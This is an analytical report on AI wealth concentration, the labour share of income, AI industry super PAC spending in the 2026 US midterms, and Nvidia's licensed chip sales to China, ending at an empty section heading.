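Rising share prices widen the wealth gap, whether the boom behind them is in AI, oil or medicine. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained about 78 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. That gain would have made a family with 60 percent of its wealth in shares 47 percent richer, and a family with 10 percent in shares 8 percent richer.

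Share prices can rise because the economy grows or because shareholders receive more of what it produces. Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson attributed about 40 percent of the growth in the value of American shares between 1989 and 2017 to income that shifted to shareholders, mostly from workers, and only about 25 percent to economic growth. Because those years came before the AI boom, much of the concentration of gains among shareholders comes from an older trend.

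AI has probably added a good deal to the wealth of the richest households. In the first nine months of 2026, the technology billionaires on Bloomberg's list of the world's richest people gained $845 billion, while everyone else on the list lost $62 billion in total. Sloan cites an estimate that founders and employees of AI start-ups in San Francisco hold more than $1.2 trillion in shares of their companies. That is only about a twelfth of what the top 0.1 percent of American households has gained since 2019. Much more AI wealth is in large listed companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, but no public data show how much of their value investors assign to AI.

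Tax policy affects how much of a gain owners keep. In 2017, Congress cut the tax rate on company profits from 35 to 21 percent, which left more profit for shareholders. In Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, two economists who both study inequality emphasised different causes for the recent rise in top wealth. Emmanuel Saez put it mainly down to the stock market, while Thomas Piketty wrote that "it's all due to policies". They may have had different periods in mind. Tax rules change slowly and cannot explain a jump within one quarter, but over several decades they influence whether a fortune grows or shrinks.

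Rents are the hardest cause to measure and the most important for the argument about competition. A share price reflects expected profits. For an investor to earn 5 percent a year from a company worth $1.75 trillion, the company must eventually make about $88 billion in annual profit, unless someone else will pay more for the shares. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in only about $105 billion a year in revenue, so buyers of Anthropic's shares are betting on a much larger market, lasting protection from rivals, or both. If competition pushed prices down to costs, as Korinek and Vipra found it nearly did in 2024, most of this wealth would disappear and customers would get the benefit.

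Competition among model developers limits the concentration of wealth by lowering prices and spreading access. In a speech at Yale in November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Barr credited "vigorous competition" with keeping access to AI fairly broad, according to ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. He warned that if a few companies came to dominate, the wealth of their owners and managers would surge.

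Still, rivalry can enrich other people. Competing AI companies buy more chips, mostly from Nvidia, so part of what they spend on competing becomes profit for Nvidia's owners. Early staff and investors in the laboratories that survive the race also gain. Antitrust enforcement addresses rents like Nvidia's, while a tax on large fortunes or capital gains would also reach ordinary share-price gains. Safety rules for AI models would do little about either rents or share-price gains.

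### Could AI push income toward owners?

Workers' share of American national income fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, long before generative AI. Barr said that measurement problems explain some of the drop but that the trend is clearly downward.

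Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that AI could take this trend to an extreme. They start from Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the return on capital is higher than the rate of economic growth. The usual objection is that capital needs workers. A factory with ten machines and one operator gains little from an eleventh machine, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel accept that this was true in the past, but argue that if AI and robots can do everything a worker does, the eleventh machine needs no operator, and owners can keep investing without raising the demand for labour.

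Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. When capital per worker grows by a factor k, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income changes by a factor of k^((σ−1)/σ). Owners' share falls as capital per worker grows if σ is below 1, and rises if σ is above 1. Suppose owners start with 40 percent of income and capital per worker grows tenfold.

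| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Owners' share of income | Wages compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 59% | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 76% | 1.6 times |
| Perfect substitution | 87% | Unchanged |

Wages can rise a good deal even while workers' share of income falls. Workers gain nothing only if machines can perfectly substitute for them. If those machines also became cheaper, wages would fall too, since no employer would pay a person more than the price of a machine that does the same job.

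Once nearly all income comes from capital, income becomes as unequal as wealth. With today's distribution of wealth, the poorer half of the population would receive about 2 percent of income. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because rich people save more and can buy into the fastest-growing companies while these are still private. Investors valued Anthropic, for example, at $461 million in 2021 and about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, and the general public could not buy its shares in between. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a highly progressive global tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous. They want the tax to be global because owners could move their capital out of any country that acted alone.

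One reply is that most past estimates of σ are below 1, and at those values more capital raises workers' share. But the estimates come from economies where machines could not do most jobs, so they provide little evidence about a world where machines could. Another reply is that growth depends on whatever remains hard to automate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automated goods can become so cheap that people spend a growing part of their income on the remaining human work. Workers can then keep a substantial share even when machines do almost everything. Trammell and Patel's conclusion therefore depends on there being very little work that only people can do, or that customers prefer people to do.

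The historical trend is also disputed. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for the whole long-run rise in capital's share of net income since 1948, which would make land and building restrictions more important than machines. His finding cannot explain the steep fall in labour's share since the pandemic, which came later. A capital tax can also reduce investment. As long as σ is finite, workers with less capital earn lower wages, so part of the tax would fall on them.

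Competition does not settle this dispute. It can remove monopoly profits, but the owners of data centres and robots would still earn an ordinary return on them, and in the bottom row of the table that return is most of the economy's income. Barr makes the milder point that competition helps to spread gains but would not reduce inequality by itself.

### Does inequality slow growth?

Concentrated wealth could weaken a country against its rivals if it slowed the economy. Economists have long tested for this effect, mostly by comparing countries. In 2014, Jonathan Ostry, Andrew Berg and Charalambos Tsangarides of the International Monetary Fund found that countries with less inequality after taxes and benefits grew faster and for longer, and that redistribution usually did no visible harm to growth. The same year, Federico Cingano estimated for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that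 a rise in inequality typical of the previous two decades would cut growth by about 0.35 percentage points a year.

Other studies contradict them. Kristin Forbes (2000) found that countries grew faster in the years after inequality rose. Robert Barro found the same year that inequality slowed growth in poor countries and was associated with slightly faster growth in rich ones. Growth also changes inequality, which makes the effect of inequality on growth hard to measure. Researchers try to isolate that effect by using earlier values of inequality to predict later ones. Aart Kraay of the World Bank showed in 2015 that these predictions were too weak to support firm conclusions in several of the best-known papers, including the IMF's.

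Cingano found that growth suffers when the gap between the poorest 40 percent and everyone else widens, probably because poor families invest less in education. He found no evidence that it suffers when the richest pull away from the rest. By that result, the loss of wealth among the poorest American families since 2022 is more worrying than the Anthropic fortunes.

A country that wastes talent also invents less. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patent records to tax returns and found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Differences in early school test scores explained only part of the gap. These findings support spending on schools and on children's contact with inventors more than they support shrinking large fortunes, though a tax on those fortunes could fund the spending.

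The study closest to the critics' concern about corruption is by Sutirtha Bagchi and Jan Svejnar (2015). They used Forbes magazine's lists of billionaires to measure wealth inequality in many countries, and sorted the billionaires by whether political connections had made them rich. Growth was slower where politically connected fortunes were larger relative to the economy, while other billionaires' fortunes had no significant effect. The sorting relied on their own reading of news reports, and the number of countries was small, but the result suggests that the effect of AI fortunes on national strength depends heavily on how their owners deal with the government.

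## Political money from the AI industry and its results

In 2026 some people with AI fortunes funded two large campaign networks with opposite aims in the midterm elections, which decided control of Congress. Their spending is documented, but the critics' second premise, that concentrated wealth buys political influence, is true only if the money also changed who won or what officials did.

### How the money reaches politics

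American law caps what one person can give a congressional candidate at $3,500 per election and bars companies from giving anything. These limits do not apply to donations to super PACs. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not restrict companies' independent election spending, reasoning that such spending does not lead to corruption. A lower court then let committees that only spend independently raise unlimited sums. A super PAC can pay for advertisements for or against a candidate but cannot give the candidate money or plan the advertisements with the campaign. It reports its donors and its spending on each candidate, known as independent expenditures, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

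Many super PACs have an affiliated nonprofit that can run ads about issues and pass money to the super PAC without naming its own donors. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, counted at least $1.9 billion from nonprofits and shell companies with undisclosed donors in the 2024 federal elections.

Companies also pay lobbyists to press their case with officials between elections. OpenSecrets, a group that compiles companies' quarterly disclosures, put federal lobbying by all industries at about $4.4 billion in 2024. It found 648 companies lobbying on AI that year, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent $24.4 million in 2024, but that covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety. Companies disclose the issues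 they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so nobody can calculate an exact total for AI.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a super PAC in September 2025, about eight times what the company spent on lobbying that whole year.

### Two networks with opposite aims

That super PAC was Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. It wants light federal regulation that would preempt, or override, stricter state laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, appeared in October 2026 to back candidates who favour data centres. According to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), a page in a campaign finance tracker, the lead committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and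 Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the two of them and the Brockmans supplied about 99 percent of the money.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network. It supports transparency rules for frontier developers and chip export controls, and opposes preemption. It too has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's lead super PAC, and several Anthropic employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

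Company loyalties explain only part of this division. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists donors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well. After the New York primary in June, OpenAI's staff protested Brockman's political giving, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, NDTV Profit reported.

### Why the totals differ

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
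|---|---|---|
| Total spending, as reported after the election | at least $54 million | over $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures reported to the FEC | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The first row comes from NDTV Profit and the second from trackers that add up FEC filings. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project by the writer Molly White, lists $37.3 million for the network as of late November. For Public First, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) lists $18.5 million and its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $7.9 million, both as of December 1.

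The FEC totals also agree with the press figures for each stage of the campaign. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of FEC records for the Intercept (Sledge, 2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million. The remaining $23.3 million is exactly the total that Citation Needed's *Public First* listed for Public First before the group began spending on the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million more in the general election, bringing its total to the $37.3 million in the filings.

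The larger totals probably include money that does not count as independent expenditures in congressional races, such as spending on staff, issue advertisements and gifts to other committees. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California candidate for the House, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. By this measure, about 70 percent of Leading the Future's spending appears in federal filings. The share is about 40 percent for Public First, which campaigns for transparency, so its spending is harder to check.

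Fundraising claims are less reliable than spending totals. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future (2026) reported to the FEC that its lead committee began the year with $39.3 million, received $25.2 million by the end of March, spent $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left. The announced total covers the nonprofit, whose accounts are private, and may include pledges not yet paid. Adding up the committees' totals would also overstate the amount raised, because $24.5 million of Think Big's $25 million came from the lead committee.

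Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks account for about $64 million of that. Smaller groups presumably spent the rest, including Guardrails Alliance, which opposes industry-backed candidates. These totals exclude state elections. Meta alone was putting $65 million into super PACs that work on state races, according to the consumer group Public Citizen.

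### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first target. It spent about $8.2 million opposing him, more than a fifth of its independent expenditures. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him according to FEC filings, or about $15 million according to press reports. That was over half of its independent expenditures.

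Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent against 39.1 percent for Micah Lasher, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter. The governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him.

Leading the Future counted the result as a victory, but it is weak evidence that money decides elections, because Bores lost even though the AI money favoured him by more than three to two. Some observers thought the attacks had helped him by making him known as an opponent of the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, pointed out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept an expert on AI regulation out of Congress without replacing him with someone who opposed regulation.

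### The general election

Both networks then spent much less. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, less than a third of it on competitive ones, and still had $34 million in hand. Sledge found that 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The main exception was South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham in a state that Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Press reports put their spending between $4.1 million and $4.8 million. Citation Needed's later total of $5.2 million probably includes filings that arrived after those reports. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent.

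Leading the Future also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republicans in close House races in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. In Florida's 25th District, the network, which favors lighter AI rules, backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won. Public First, which favors stricter rules, spent $857,000 through its Republican arm to support his Republican opponent. A candidate's party is therefore a poor guide to which network supports them.

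Several of Public First's candidates could directly affect policy. They include Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws and will now sit in the House. Public First's nominal opponents also supported candidates who agree with it on some points. For example, Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the biggest beneficiaries of Leading the Future, wants federal guardrails.

### Elon Musk and the other large donors

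Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as both AI networks said they had. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of it went to Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mostly to Republicans, more than twice what they gave Leading the Future. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, spent $166 million.

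Nobody can say how much of Musk's political spending concerned AI, because he also owns companies that make cars, rockets and satellites, and has strong views on immigration and public spending. Counting all of it therefore overstates what AI companies have paid to get the policies they want. But a politician who regulates AI has to consider all of his interests at once, so counting only committees with AI in their stated purpose understates the political influence of people with AI fortunes.

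Both sums are small compared with total American election spending. Super PACs reported $2.72 billion of independent expenditures in the 2023–24 cycle, according to the FEC (2025), though that cycle included a presidential election. The two AI networks' $64 million would have been about 2 percent of that total. The networks gained importance by concentrating their money on a few primaries, where turnout is low and voters cannot use party labels to choose.

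### Hidden payments and hidden donors

The amount Leading the Future spent against Bores is public, but it is much harder to find out who made the advertisements. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising the Intercept's analysis, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations.

The Intercept's finding follows a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, filed with the FEC in May. Federal law requires political committees to disclose whom they pay. The complaint alleges that American Mission and Think Big each paid more than 90 percent of its spending to a single company. The two companies they paid had registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

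Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) records a payment of $499,907 in June to Lantern Production Consultants LLC of Sparks, Nevada, for television and streaming advertisements about McAdams. American Mission reported payments to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC of Reno. The reports do not show which agencies did the work or whether the two companies kept any of the money. Campaigns sometimes use intermediaries to hide their strategy from opponents, which may be legal. The allegation that these two companies were not genuine suppliers remains unproven.

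Public First Action, a nonprofit, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic said its gift to the group must not pay for elections, yet the group gave at least $23 million to the Public First network's two party-facing super PACs, which was most of what they raised. If Anthropic's condition held, that money came from other donors. Even then, a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work frees more of its remaining money for elections.

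### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races, with two results still open when NDTV Profit counted them. This is weak evidence that the network's support changed results, because it mostly chose likely winners. About 85 percent or more of House incumbents seeking re-election have won in every election since the mid-1960s.

Leading the Future's record could come from picking likely winners. Even if its money had no effect, a donor who backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning and 8 who each had a 40 percent chance would expect 38 + 3.2 = 41.2 victories, almost exactly Leading the Future's result.

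Public First's lower win rate does not show that its money worked less well. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, as *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports. That national swing affected candidates whatever they thought about AI. Measuring the effect of money on votes would require comparing similar candidates who differed only in whether a network supported them.

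Donors may also support a likely winner because they want a friend in office. Their money would then be well spent on access even if it won few votes. But the winner may not back their policies. Leading the Future spent $2 million campaigning for the Florida Republican Byron Donalds, who as governor-elect came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Political money can also have effects that don't appear in any filing. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), by the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, models an interest group that gets what it wants partly by threatening to fund a politician's opponent. If the threat works, the group never has to pay. A super PAC with $20 million in the bank can threaten to spend $8 million against each of many legislators, because it expects to carry out the threat against very few. Leading the Future ended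 the election with just over $20 million.

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, made the same charge about its opening campaign. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quoted her as saying the campaign was meant to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking risks on AI safety. Her explanation is plausible but hard to test, since a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has good reason to give another explanation. Better evidence would be a fall, after Bores's defeat, in the number of AI bills from legislators with competitive primaries compared with those in safe ones.

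The result in November may have weakened the industry's threat to politicians who oppose it. Bores's defeat suggested that opposing the industry was politically risky, but Graham's suggested that accepting its help was too. The industry can still stop a law without winning many elections. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to proceed, so 41 opponents can block one, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded its critics after the vote.

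### What research finds about money and policy

A long-standing puzzle in research on political money is why companies spend so little. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder compared what industries gave with what they stood to gain. Defence companies and their employees gave about $10.6 million in the 2000 elections, when the government was buying about $134 billion of military goods. If those gifts had secured even 1 percent of the contracts, each dollar would have brought in about $126. If companies could buy policy that cheaply, they would surely give much more.

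The three researchers also reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Legislators' party, beliefs and voters explained far more. The researchers concluded that most giving is a form of participation, which people enjoy and do more of as they get richer, and is only rarely an investment.

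The AI industry fits the puzzle in the 2003 paper. The two networks' combined $117 million is about 18 cents for every $1,000 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. But the paper describes a system in which most money came in limited gifts from many individuals. It predates super PACs, and a single gift of $25 million is hard to explain as ordinary participation. Studies of recorded votes also miss influence at earlier stages, when committees decide which bills reach a vote and what they contain. The iceberg theory could also explain the puzzle, since threats cost less than gifts.

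Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested the earlier stage, access to officials, in a field experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal campaign group asked the offices of 191 members of Congress to meet local supporters, all of whom had donated to campaigns, about a bill. The group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The member or the chief of staff attended in 12.5 percent of cases when the office knew about the donations and 2.4 percent when it did not. Visitors identified as donors were three to four times as likely to meet the member or any senior official.

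This experiment is the strongest evidence that money buys something, because the offices told about the donations were chosen at random. But it only covers access. It does not show whether the meetings changed any votes, and seven out of eight offices that knew about the donations still sent neither the member nor the chief of staff to the meeting. The visitors were also ordinary donors unknown to the offices. Andreessen or Amodei could probably get a meeting without donating, because they run important companies.

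*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) used 1,779 survey questions about national policies proposed between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. It compared the views of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income and organised interest groups. Policies that one in five affluent people supported passed about 18 percent of the time, and those that four in five supported passed about 45 percent of the time. Once the analysis accounted for affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect of their own.

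Critics question how much such a comparison can show. Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell from a statistical model which group the government is following. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulated data that the method could find almost no influence for middle-income people even when they had plenty. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reexamined the cases and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the policies. The rich got their way on 53 percent of the 185 policies where the groups disagreed.

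Gilens and Page's affluent group starts at a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. It includes many doctors and managers, so the results for it are weak evidence about billionaires. Their separate finding that business groups had more influence than groups representing the wider public is more relevant to AI companies. Neither finding shows that campaign money was the cause. Well-off people are also more likely to vote, know officials and become officials.

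Together these studies support a modest version of the critics' second premise. Money reliably helps donors gain access to legislators but seldom changes recorded votes in a way researchers can detect. It may have more effect on obscure provisions than on questions voters follow. AI regulation was obscure until recently. If it stays prominent, as voters' hostility to data centres suggests it might, legislators will have more to lose by siding with donors.

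### Does market power buy political power?

Nothing so far links political influence to competition in particular. Rich people can finance campaigns whether their companies face many rivals or none. The critics' argument is stronger if market power makes influence easier to get or more valuable.

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who favours free markets, described a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence, in which people use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money. He argued that a company earning rents, or profits above the competitive level, has both a reason to seek state protection and the funds to do so. In a competitive industry, each company has less to spend and would pay the full cost of lobbying for a rule that also helped its rivals. Zingales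 thought that an independent press, independent prosecutors and limits on campaign money could break the circle. His paper illustrates the theory with historical examples but does not test it.

In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tested whether mergers increase companies' political spending, using American merger and lobbying records from 1999 to 2017. They followed companies before and after mergers, and in a second analysis used changes in share prices that made some mergers more likely for reasons unrelated to politics. Lobbying by the companies and their trade associations rose substantially after mergers and stayed higher. The evidence that campaign contributions rose was weaker.

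A small example shows why a merger might have this effect. Suppose a favourable rule is worth 60 to an industry of five equal companies, and winning it costs 15. Each company would gain 12, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If two of them merge, the new company gains 24 and will pay. The theory has a limit, though, because all five could instead share the cost through a trade association and pay 3 each. Leading the Future works much like such an association for investors in AI.

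Rivalry has a different effect when a rule helps one company at another's expense. If a rule would move money from one developer to another, each has a reason to spend up to that amount fighting over it. They would have no reason to fight if they merged. Competition can therefore increase political spending while making its result less one-sided. The Bores primary resembles this case, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, paid for opposite sides. A legislator who angers one network can now hope for help from the other.

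The rivalry between the two networks offers protection only on questions where they disagree. Both promote AI and get most of their known money from the technology industry. Public First supports transparency, export controls and state authority, but its platform has no plan to tax AI fortunes or break up large companies. On those subjects, its donors' interests may be close to those of Leading the Future's donors. Anthropic might also gain from rules that cost its smaller rivals more, so its support for regulation doesn't prove that the rules serve the public.

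The evidence on outright corruption comes from comparisons between countries. In *Rents, Competition, and Corruption* (1999), Alberto Ades and Rafael Di Tella compared business people's ratings of corruption in each country with measures of competition there. Corruption was higher where trade barriers or distance sheltered companies from foreign rivals, where a few companies dominated the economy, and where competition law was weak. They estimated that Italy's lower exposure to foreign competition accounted for almost a third of the difference in corruption between Italy and Austria. They argued that sheltered companies earn larger profits, so officials who control permits or contracts can demand more from them.

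Corruption can also weaken competition, since officials may sell protection from rivals. Ades and Di Tella tried to separate this from competition's effect on corruption by using features such as a country's size and distance from its trading partners, which officials cannot change. However, the surveys they used record opinions about bribery in the 1980s and early 1990s, and bribery is different from legal campaign spending in the United States.

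For AI, the finding is most relevant to measures that would ban Chinese models from the American market. Such a ban might be necessary for security, but it would also shield American developers from their main foreign rivals and raise the value of every exemption, licence and contract that officials control.

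## Case reports on AI companies and government decisions

Licences to sell advanced AI chips are worth billions of dollars, and American officials decide who gets them. A company therefore has a strong incentive to persuade those officials that its interests match the country's. Case reports describe some of these attempts in more detail than campaign records can.

An official who sides with a company may be returning a favour, may work for an agency that the industry has captured, or may honestly think the company is right about strategy. Each explanation predicts different evidence. If officials are returning favours, people who paid should do better than similar people who did not. If the industry has captured the agency, the agency should repeatedly decide in the industry's favour, whether or not anyone pays, and do little to check what companies tell it. If the disagreement over strategy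 is honest, there should be people with nothing to gain on both sides, and some decisions should cost the industry money.

A single case can show that one of these mechanisms exists, but not how common it is. Suppose officials make 1,000 licensing decisions, and improper payments influence either 5 or 50 of them. If reporters can uncover only five, the public reads about five scandals either way. Reporters also seldom write about companies that asked for a favour and didn't get it.

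### How Nvidia came to need permission

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions just below the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The company cut the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. When BIS restricted those chips too, in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, a scaled-down H100 suited to running finished models.

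In 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, then approved sales in August on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, had already objected. Wccftech, a technology news site, quoted him as saying that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek.

The payment raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute bars BIS from charging for licences. It also fit badly with the reason for the controls, since paying 15 percent would not make the H20 safer if it endangered national security, and Nvidia should not have needed to pay if it was harmless. The payment gave the government a financial reason to approve sales that it had restricted for security, though it was not bribery in the usual sense, because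 the money was for the government, not for any official personally.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200, this time for a 25 percent payment. BIS then began reviewing licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales could not reduce supply to American customers or exceed half the quantity shipped to them, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The government would collect its 25 percent as an import duty when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing.

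### Dependence or a gift to a rival

Nvidia argued that selling chips to China serves the United States. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive said the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. On this argument, developers write software for the chips they can buy. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's, they learn to use Huawei's, and their money pays for Huawei's next design. Eventually Huawei can sell both its chips and the software written for them abroad.

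Huawei's progress made this argument more persuasive in Washington. Its CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Huawei chips, beats one of Nvidia's best systems on some measures but uses nearly four times as much electricity, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*. Officials compromised by allowing sales of the H200 but not the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, hoping to slow China's push for independence and preserve the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

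Opponents reply that compute is probably the largest part of that lead, and that the H200 can train modern models. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee not to treat the sales as a routine commercial matter, MeriTalk reported. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten chip licensing, despite opposition within the White House, according to Roll Call (2026).

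Both arguments may be right, because they concern different periods. More chips would help Chinese developers within months, while dependence on Nvidia would hold back Chinese chipmakers over years. The chips are the greater worry if AI transforms military power very soon, and Huawei is the greater worry if the contest lasts decades.

The dependence argument also holds only if Beijing cooperates, and Beijing has been reluctant. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted the companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. China would then use American chips for training, where they do most to narrow the lead, and keep the rest of the market for its own manufacturers. Beijing's caution suggests that it sees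 dependence as a real disadvantage, but it also makes China unlikely to accept enough dependence to justify the sales.

### What had reached China by late 2026

Officials and reporters often confused chips that Washington had approved with chips that China had received. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (February 2026) cited a Commerce Department official's testimony. Licensing records became public in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* covers Nvidia's later results.

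| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| February 24, 2026 | Nvidia had sold no H200s to China |
| May 2026 | Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200 |
| November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each |
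| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China |

CNA reports that by late October an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was about $300,000, or $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would amount to about 64,000 chips, so the company had probably not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold. The sales were only about 2 percent of its revenue.

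Beijing had limited H200 sales more than Washington had. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that Beijing worried, among other things, that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. The chips took that route so that Washington could legally collect its 25 percent.

While politicians argued over the H200, Chinese developers were also renting computing time in overseas data centres that held better, newer Nvidia chips, which the United States does not let the company sell to China. BIS restricted this in November 2026. Moonshot then cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

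### Money and access around the chip decisions

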